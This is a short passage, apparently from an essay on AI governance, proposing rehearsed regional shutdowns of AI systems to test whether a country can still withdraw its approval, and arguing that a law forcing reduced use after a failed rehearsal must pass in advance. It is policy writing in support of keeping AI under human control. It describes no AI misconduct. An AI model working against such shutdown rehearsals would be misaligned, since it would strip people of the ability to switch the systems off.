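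Rehearsed shutdowns could give a rougher warning. If a region couldn't get through a week without the systems, or an operator found a reason not to switch them off, the country would be close to the point where it could no longer withdraw its approval, or already past it. A law could then require the country to reduce its use of the systems until a rehearsal succeeded. Parliament would have to pass that law before approval, because after a failed rehearsal the hospitals and companies that depended on the systems would have the strongest reasons to oppose it.
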